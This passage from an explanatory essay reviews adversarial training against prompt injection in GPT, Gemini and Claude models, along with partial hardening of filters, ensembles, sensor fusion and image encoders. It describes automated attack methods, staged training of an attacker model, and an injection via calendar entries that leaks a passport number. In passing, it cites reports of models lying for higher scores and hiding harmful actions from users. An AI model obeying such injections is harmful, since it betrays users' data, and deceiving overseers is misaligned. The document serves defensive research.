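It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart, and OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. Isolating the effect would require comparing GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Still, general progress is unlikely to explain a rise of 90 percentage points on a class of attack that GPT-Red specialised in.

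Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its rules also limit the attacker to tampering with one tool response or a small set of files. This threat model excludes an attacker who can plant text in both an email and a calendar entry that refers to it.

### Gemini and an unfamiliar tool

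To test its training more directly, Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injections in emails and other sources but left out calendar events, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They then built new attacks against the finished model that tried to steal a passport number mentioned earlier in the conversation.

They used three automated attacks. TAP is the tree search from the PIPETTE tests. Actor-Critic uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps the tokens that make it more likely to succeed. The table shows the percentage of test conversations in which each attack's best injection worked.

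| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The fall averaged 47 percentage points but varied widely between attacks. Robustness carried over to the calendar completely against Beam Search, partly against Actor-Critic and hardly at all against TAP. A developer who had tested the calendar only with Beam Search would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

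Shi and colleagues say that they would also have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at testing it with stored attacks. They used 1,799 prompts with injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

As with OpenAI's results, the two models differ in more than adversarial training, and here the other differences may have hidden some of the training's benefit. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably made the natural-language attacks harder to stop, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

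### Paid attackers with many attempts

OpenAI had earlier tested a smaller model against people who could keep revising their attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts system instructions first, then those of the application's developer, then the user's, and text returned by tools last.

The training tasks are simple, such as never revealing a certain PIN, so that a short program can check whether the model obeyed. An attacker model writes a lower-priority message that conflicts with the rule, tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks adapt to the model during training, so these are in-loop attacks. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, to discourage blanket refusals.

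After training, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but gains on prompt injection tests varied widely. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's own stored set, up from 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, the score rose only from 88% to 91%.

For the human test, OpenAI hired 127 people and paid bounties for successful attacks. They got the original model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task. Against the trained model they succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, despite averaging 52 attempts. This is stronger evidence than the stored attacks provide, because people could respond to what the model did. But the tasks were of the same 19 types as those in training, so the test covered new attacks only on the kinds of rules used in training.

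The researchers also trained an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate was low at first but climbed steadily during training, so the model still had weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find. The finished model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

### Tests from outside the company

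Human attackers are a useful check on GPT-Red because they don't share its training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply to the user.

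Participants in the competition broke all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had used adversarial training to develop Gemini 2.5, although its published tests used the smaller Flash version. The competition did not include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without adversarial training, so the model might have done even worse without it.

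OpenAI later replayed human attacks from this competition against GPT-5.6. None succeeded, after the researchers corrected one case that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This is encouraging because people wrote these attacks and OpenAI lists them among its held-out tests. However, Dziemian and colleagues had shared attack data with the developers whose models they tested, so OpenAI's researchers may already have known some of the attacks.

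Replayed attacks are also much easier to resist than new ones, as the Gemini results showed. Many of the competition's successful attacks had beaten weaker models and worked badly on stronger ones. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. In *GPT-Red* (2026), its announcement of the work, OpenAI says that its latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests.

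In a harder test, Yin, Jin and colleagues at Penn State and Purdue (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026) trained their own 4-billion-parameter attacker model against Luna and Terra, two members of the GPT-5.6 family. When they trained it directly against either model, the attacker never found a successful attack and so had nothing to learn from. They then trained it in stages, first against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

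The attacker also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model it had never trained against, while a standard fixed attack succeeded in none.

The tests in *Climbing the Hill* included the coding tasks used to train the attacker, which may have raised the averages. But the attacker also succeeded against Terra in 45.0% of cases involving everyday tasks and 31.7% of those involving shopping, though it wasn't trained on either. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, it succeeded in 29.9% of cases.

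These results don't directly contradict the rate of under 4% in the *GPT-Red* paper, because OpenAI used different tasks and a higher reasoning setting, and counted individual attempts. The paper also doesn't specify which GPT-5.6 model OpenAI tested. Still, a much smaller attacker beat Terra often enough to make it hard to argue that resistance to GPT-Red amounts to general resistance.

Newer models did better in at least one outside comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a December 2026 tracker from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*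 gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Google's models have gone from last place in the 2025 competition to first place in this tracker. The tests differ, so the change in rank doesn't measure the improvement precisely, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself, controls the findings and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But it also runs private evaluations for AI developers, which makes it less independent than a university group with no such clients.

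### Attempts and other safeguards

These tests differ in what counts as a success, how long the attacker could try, and whether anything besides the model was blocking attacks.

| Model and test | Who ran it | Attempts | Other safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, live attacks by GPT-Red | OpenAI | Number not stated; the attacker could query the model | Off | Under 4% of attempts |
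| GPT-5.6, replayed human attacks | OpenAI | Stored attacks | Not stated | 0%, after one correction |
| GPT-5-Mini after training, human attackers | OpenAI, with 127 paid workers | 52 per task on average | Off | 11.7% of tasks |
| The same model with an output monitor | OpenAI, with the same pool of workers | 43 per task on average | On | 7.1% of tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calendar, TAP | Google | 2,160 queries to develop the best injection | Off | 94.6% of conversations |
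| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | Gray Swan, with developers and government institutes | About 12,000 in total | Not stated; extended reasoning was off | 0.5% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, trained attacker | Penn State and Purdue | 10 per case | Any built into the public interface | 45.0% of cases |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tracker | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | iAfrica doesn't say | 2.3% |

A model can have a serious weakness even if few attempts against it succeed. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Terra, the trained attacker succeeded on 18.3% of single attempts and on 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. If every attempt on every case had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have broken about 87% of cases. The lower figure of 45.0% suggests that some cases were much harder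 than others, and an attacker can look for the easy ones.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against those hidden in outside content. If each hidden injection had an independent 2.87% chance of working, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 25% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if a few tasks account for most failures, or higher if the attacker is stronger than the one in OpenAI's test.

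Safeguards outside the model can matter more than its training. In the Gemini calendar test, Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The warning cut the TAP attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training against these attacks, so most of the protection came from the warning.

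The output monitor in the *IH-Challenge* experiments was a second copy of the trained model that checked each reply for broken rules. It lowered the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from about 31 tasks to 19, though some of that difference could be chance. It also slowed the trained attacker's progress. Several other additions that had helped the original GPT-5-Mini, such as repeating the higher-priority instructions after the attacker's text, gave the trained model little extra protection against stored attacks.

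Some safeguards are also hard to use outside a test. In its warning, Google tells the model not to share private information, but a user may want an assistant to send a passport number to an airline.

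## Systems in which only some models are adversarially trained

Many of the safeguards outside a model are models too. An attacker may be able to fool an email filter, just as they can fool the assistant behind it, so the developer has to decide whether to harden the filter, the assistant or both. The right choice depends a lot on how the system connects them.

### Alternative routes and models in series

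Suppose an office assistant receives outside data through emails, uploaded files and calendar invitations, each read by a different model. (All the figures in this subsection are illustrative.) The developer has adversarially trained only the email and file models. Attacks succeed 4% of the time on each of those two models and 60% of the time on the calendar model. An attacker who discovers this will send calendar invitations, so the system's attack success rate is effectively 60%. The average over the three routes is about 23%, which makes the system look much safer than it is.

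Lowering the email model's rate from 4% to 1% wouldn't help, because the attacker would still have a route that works 60% of the time. Hardening the calendar model until its rate was also 4% would make a large difference. An attacker who tried each route once would still get in about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent.

Now suppose every email goes through a filter and then to the assistant, so an attack has to get past both. The filter misses 10% of attacks and the assistant fails on 30%. The chance that an attack succeeds is

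$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{filter misses})\times P(\text{assistant fails}\mid\text{filter misses})$$

If the failures are independent, the assistant fails on 30% of the attacks that the filter misses, so 3% of all attacks succeed against both. If the assistant fails on every attack that the filter misses, the figure is 10%. It could also be zero, if whatever gets an attack past the filter also stops it from working on the assistant. The developer can't tell from the two separate failure rates which of these figures is closest to the truth.

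They also don't show how much hardening one model improves the system. Suppose adversarial training halves the assistant's failure rate to 15%. If failures are independent, the system's failure rate also halves, to 1.5%. But if every attack that the filter misses still works on the assistant, the system's failure rate stays at 10%.

Even a 3% success rate per attempt is high if the attacker can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. At a 10% rate, it is over 99%. Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this, and one who keeps resending an ineffective attack will do worse.

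### Why models fail on the same attacks

Models often fail together because of attack transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also works on another. For example, an attacker gets a hostile file past the malware detector with weights (2, −1) by changing the file's features from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.5). A second detector, with weights (3, −2), scores the original file at 1.1 and the altered one at −0.4, so it also misses the altered file, even though the attacker never examined that detector. Both detectors' scores rise with the first feature and fall with the second, so the same change lowers both.

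A third detector adds the two features and subtracts 0.2. It scores 0.5 on both versions of the file, so the attack doesn't transfer. It misses the file at (0.2, −0.1), but the original detector flags it there. Neither detector is robust on its own, but if the developer blocks a file whenever either one flags it, no change of up to 0.3 per feature gets this file through. The attacker would have to raise the second feature by at least 0.2 to fool the original detector and lower it by at least 0.2 to fool the third.

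Unfortunately, the models in one system often resemble each other. Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same features, and a shared architecture makes them more likely to combine those features in similar ways. Models fine-tuned from a common base model start with the same weights, and fine-tuning may leave much of the base model's behaviour intact.

There is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) made jailbreaks on several pretrained language models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks transferred best to versions of the model they were made on. If a company fine-tuned its assistant and its filter from the same open model, the two would be more likely to fail together, and an attacker could look for shared weaknesses in the public base model without querying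 the company's system.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and compared 380 pairs of models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models' activations placed the same harmless prompts close together. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, but they transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. Choosing a filter from a different family is therefore sensible, but the filter may still fail on the same attacks as the main model. Training one model to imitate another's ordinary replies also increased transfer, so a developer who makes a small filter by copying the main model's behaviour may copy some of its weaknesses.

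Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether jailbreaks made for large models also work on small ones, as a basis for a filter. If they do, the developer could first run each prompt through a small model, which takes little compute, and look for signs of a jailbreak. This filter needs to share the main model's weaknesses, whereas developers normally want two models in series to have different ones.

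### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their answers, often by averaging. One model without adversarial training can make the combined answer wrong. Suppose that, on an attacked image with two possible labels, an adversarially trained network gives the correct label a probability of 70% and a network without adversarial training gives it 1%. The average is 35.5%, so the ensemble chooses the wrong label, although the adversarially trained network alone would have chosen the right one.

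Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared several ways of training pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. In one, they attacked the pair's averaged prediction and updated both networks together. In another, they adversarially trained each network separately and then averaged the predictions. The jointly trained pair was more robust than the separately trained pair, and it also did better than a single adversarially trained network of about the same total size. A plausible reason is that joint training includes the attacks that fool the combination, which may differ from those that fool either network alone. The accuracy of a pair with no adversarial training fell to nearly 0% when the attack ran for long enough.

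The researchers didn't include a pair with only one hardened network, which would have tested partial coverage. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a newer comparison of intrusion detectors, also leaves out this case. It compares ordinary ensembles, hardened single models and a hardened ensemble. Under transferred attacks, the ordinary ensembles' balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless traffic) averaged 0.87, lower than that of some single models. The paper attributes this to weaknesses that several members share.

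*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists several training methods for making the members' weaknesses differ, including TRS, which trains the members to have dissimilar loss gradients. In the malware example, this would favour pairing the original detector with the one that adds its features rather than with its near copy. TRS only works if the developer can train the members together, so it is little use for models from different suppliers.

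### Filters in front of a language model

The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters reduce attack success on curated sets of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Adaptive attacks are much harder to stop, and the best filter that Nasr and colleagues tested let through 71% of them. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that filters cut attack success to 0% on one fixed dataset, but a different attack, prepared without access to the target system, succeeded 33% of the time.

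One kind of filter can catch attacks that another misses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a detector for sudden changes in writing style. In a small test, it caught all the ordinary injections but none of the 20 adapted to evade it. A stack that also included other detectors caught all 20, but 14 after Munirathinam removed one of its classifiers. In a separate test on 30 business documents with hidden injections, the style detector caught none and a combination of detectors caught 73%.

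This supports combining detectors that look for different things. It isn't strong evidence that the stack would resist a capable attacker, because Munirathinam adapted the 20 attacks to evade one detector rather than the whole stack. He is also an independent researcher testing his own software, and 20 attacks is a very small sample.

None of these experiments shows whether a developer should harden the filter, the main model or both. OpenAI's test of GPT-5-Mini with an output monitor comes close, but the monitor was a second copy of the hardened model, so both parts had the same training. To measure what each part contributes, researchers would need to test all four combinations of hardened and unhardened filter and model, with attacks adapted to each.

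### Cameras, LiDAR and radar

Research on self-driving cars comes closer to that comparison. These cars often combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained models that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists on attacks against the camera, the LiDAR or both. They then attacked each sensor's data separately.

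Training against attacks on the whole camera image often made the network perform worse. When the network combined the two sensors' data at its input, this training made it less robust to all camera attacks except very strong ones, which defeated every version. It also became much less robust to LiDAR attacks, which it hadn't trained on. Its score on clean data, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.361 to 0.200. Training against LiDAR attacks improved resistance to attacks on the whole LiDAR scan, but usually reduced resistance to camera attacks.

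Training on both sensors together avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly. Some networks trained this way were still less robust to certain attacks than the original network. Restricting the training attacks to the areas of the image that contained cars generally worked better than attacking the whole image, so an unrealistic perturbation set was part of the problem.

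These results suggest that hardening one part of a system may affect the rest. But the researchers trained a single network with two inputs, so training on camera attacks could change weights that also processed LiDAR data. Two separate models wouldn't interfere in this way, though a change in one model's output could still affect the next. The researchers also used a fast one-step attack for training and only 202 test scenes in their main experiments.

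Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) had much better results in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* from training only the part of the model that combines the inputs. Their car detector used a camera image and two depth maps. An attack on the camera image alone cut its average precision on cars from 93.5 to 14.3. They then added a small network that detects which input disagrees with the other two, and adversarially trained it together with the layers that combine the inputs. They left the networks that process each input unchanged.

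Under an attack designed to account for this defence, the detector scored 85.1, while its score on clean data fell by only about three points. The trained part contained about 3.3% of the system's parameters. Yang and colleagues didn't train the whole system adversarially for comparison, so full adversarial training might have done better or worse.

The method relies on two uncompromised inputs outvoting a third, but an attacker can target several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that fooled the camera and LiDAR at the same time, and another experiment that used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together. Although the sensors work on different physical principles, they all observe the same object, so an attacker can still make them fail together.

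If the budget covers adversarial training for only one sensor, the developer should first measure how much damage attacks on each sensor do. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found that camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks, partly because the designs rely mainly on the camera. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that concentrating training on the most vulnerable types of input made them more robust and maintained performance on the others. Wang and colleagues found otherwise with cameras and LiDAR, so a developer can't count on either result without testing.

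### Hardening only the image encoder

Many language models that accept pictures contain two separately trained networks. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Defences for these systems generally replace only the encoder with a hardened version, because adversarial training of the whole system from scratch costs too much, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. This approach also lets developers reuse the hardened encoder in other systems and preserves the language model's abilities, as *AdPO* (2025) notes.

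In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adversarially training the second network too. They trained an encoder against attacks from the start and connected it to a language model in the usual way. In other versions, they also used attacked images when training the combined system to answer questions. The table shows scores on a set of questions about pictures. Each column heading gives the most an attack could change each pixel value.

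| Adversarial training | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Encoder only, by brief fine-tuning | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| Encoder only, from the start | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Encoder from the start, then the combined system at 4/255 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Encoder from the start, then the combined system at 8/255 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the benefit came from hardening the encoder. Training the combined system at 8/255 then added 11 points under the stronger attack but only about one point under the weaker one, a gain too small to mean much with 500 test questions. It also lowered the score on clean images by about five points. A developer who expects only small changes to images might reasonably stop after hardening the encoder.

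This is the closest thing here to a comparison of partial and full implementation, but it is imperfect. The second stage also kept adjusting the encoder, at a much lower learning rate, so the extra robustness may not have come from the language model. The encoder trained from the start was also larger than the one in the first two rows. All the attacks were on images, so the table doesn't show how the language model would handle a hostile text prompt.

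*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a combined system was noticeably less robust when its encoder had been adversarially trained only on ImageNet classification than when the encoder had first gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text. An encoder that scores well when tested alone may therefore not make the system that uses it robust.

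No published experiment seems to compare partial with full implementation directly. Such an experiment would take a system of separate security-critical models, adversarially train one model in one version and all of them in another, and test both versions against the same adaptive attacker. The results for ensembles, sensors and encoders are useful, but estimates of how much a real system would gain from full implementation are still largely guesswork.

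### Incomplete training within one model

A developer can also leave the adversarial training of a single model incomplete, for example by using few adversarial examples. Suppose a fraction *a* of the training examples are adversarial. Training then minimises

$$(1-a)\,L_{\text{clean}}+a\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

In an invented example, one version of a model has a loss of 0.2 on clean inputs and 1.5 on attacked ones, and another has 0.4 and 0.9. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples, their combined losses are 0.85 and 0.65, so training favours the second, more robust version. With 10% adversarial examples, the losses are 0.33 and 0.45, so training favours the first. The switch comes at 25% for these losses, but nothing suggests that one ratio suits every model.

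Developers have used different ratios of clean to adversarial examples, from the equal weighting chosen by Grefenstette and colleagues to training only on adversarial examples. In *Practical considerations for adversarial training*, Sengphanith, Marez and Parameswaran (2024) still listed the best ratio as an open question, along with whether it depends on the model's complexity. It makes sense to try several ratios and choose according to how much harm false alarms and missed attacks would do.

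Training only some layers saves computation, but it can't always work, because the later layers receive only the features that the earlier layers compute. If an attack gives a picture of a stop sign exactly the same features as a speed-limit sign, the later layers can't learn to tell them apart. The fusion method of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because the other two inputs still carry the missing information. Wang and colleagues tried to adversarially train a combined system that had no other input carrying that information and whose image encoder they hadn't hardened, and the resulting model failed completely.

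Later fine-tuning can also undo some of the adversarial training, as ordinary updates did with the Android malware detectors of McFadden and colleagues. Freezing the hardened part may help. The system in the third row of the table above kept much of its robustness when its language model had ordinary training and its hardened encoder stayed frozen. But a developer who wants to teach the encoder something new has to change its weights and then attack the system again.

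Weaknesses may survive fine-tuning better than robustness does, as the jailbreaks that carried over from base models suggest.

### When to harden one model and when to harden all

Adversarially training only some models makes the most sense when the budget is small, outsiders can reach only one model, and reliable controls back that model up. Suppose a system has five models of equal size, and each takes one day to train normally. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack raises that to about 11 days per model, so the whole system takes about 15 days if one model is hardened and 55 if all five are. If the other four models handle only data the company produces itself, the extra 40 days would probably be better spent on stronger attacks against the exposed model or on its attack list.

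The controls behind the model can be ordinary software. If software blocks every payment to a new account until a person approves it, an attacker who completely controls the assistant still has to get that person's approval. Attackers can't use gradients to search for inputs that defeat a fixed rule like this, and the rule doesn't share the assistant's weaknesses. It may protect the company better than hardening another model would, provided that the assistant can't change the rule and the person checks each payment before approving it.

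The argument for adversarially training every model is that attackers can choose which one to target. If a developer hardens only the model that receives the most attacks today, attackers may switch to another. Models deep inside the system may also be more exposed than they look. For example, an assistant might never read an email directly but receive a summary written by another model. If the attacker's instructions survive in the summary, they reach the assistant, which may treat them as trustworthy because they came from inside the system.

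Adversarially training every model is the better default when several models read data from outsiders and an error in any of them could release something valuable. But I wouldn't apply it in every case, because the camera and LiDAR results show that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and even robustness.

 

### Choosing which models to train

A developer can use these results to decide where to start. For example, an assistant might read emailed invoices and pay them. One model extracts text from the attached files, a filter screens the text, and the assistant decides what to pay.

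1. **Trace the untrusted inputs.** The developer lists everything an outsider can write or alter and follows it through the system. Munirathinam names user messages, retrieved documents, emails and tool responses as possible sources. Stored data counts too, such as a supplier's name that the system copied from an old invoice.
2. **Mark the decisions that matter.** These are the points where the system grants access or triggers an action, which here means making a payment or changing a supplier's bank details. Any model between an untrusted input and one of these points is a candidate for hardening, including the text extractor. Munirathinam describes a tool called TaintP2X that does similar tracing automatically, by checking whether untrusted data can reach sensitive operations.
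3. **Work out how the models connect.** If invoices can also arrive through a website that bypasses the filter, that is an alternative route and needs its own test. For models in series, the developer should collect the attacks that get past the filter and measure how often those same attacks fool the assistant. Multiplying the two separate failure rates isn't enough.
4. **Harden the model that limits the attacker most.** With alternative routes, this is usually a model on the weakest route. In a series, it may be cheaper to replace the filter with one from a different model family, or to add a fixed rule before the payment.
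5. **Test the whole system after each change.** The test should cover every route, with new attacks adapted to the changed system as well as the old ones, and ordinary invoices to check that the assistant still pays them correctly. Retraining a model, accepting a supplier's update and connecting a new tool all count as changes.

The order in which models need hardening may change as the work proceeds. If hardening cuts the attack success rate on the weakest route from 60% to 3% while two other routes stay at 4%, those two become the attacker's best options, and more training on the first model would bring little benefit until they are hardened too.
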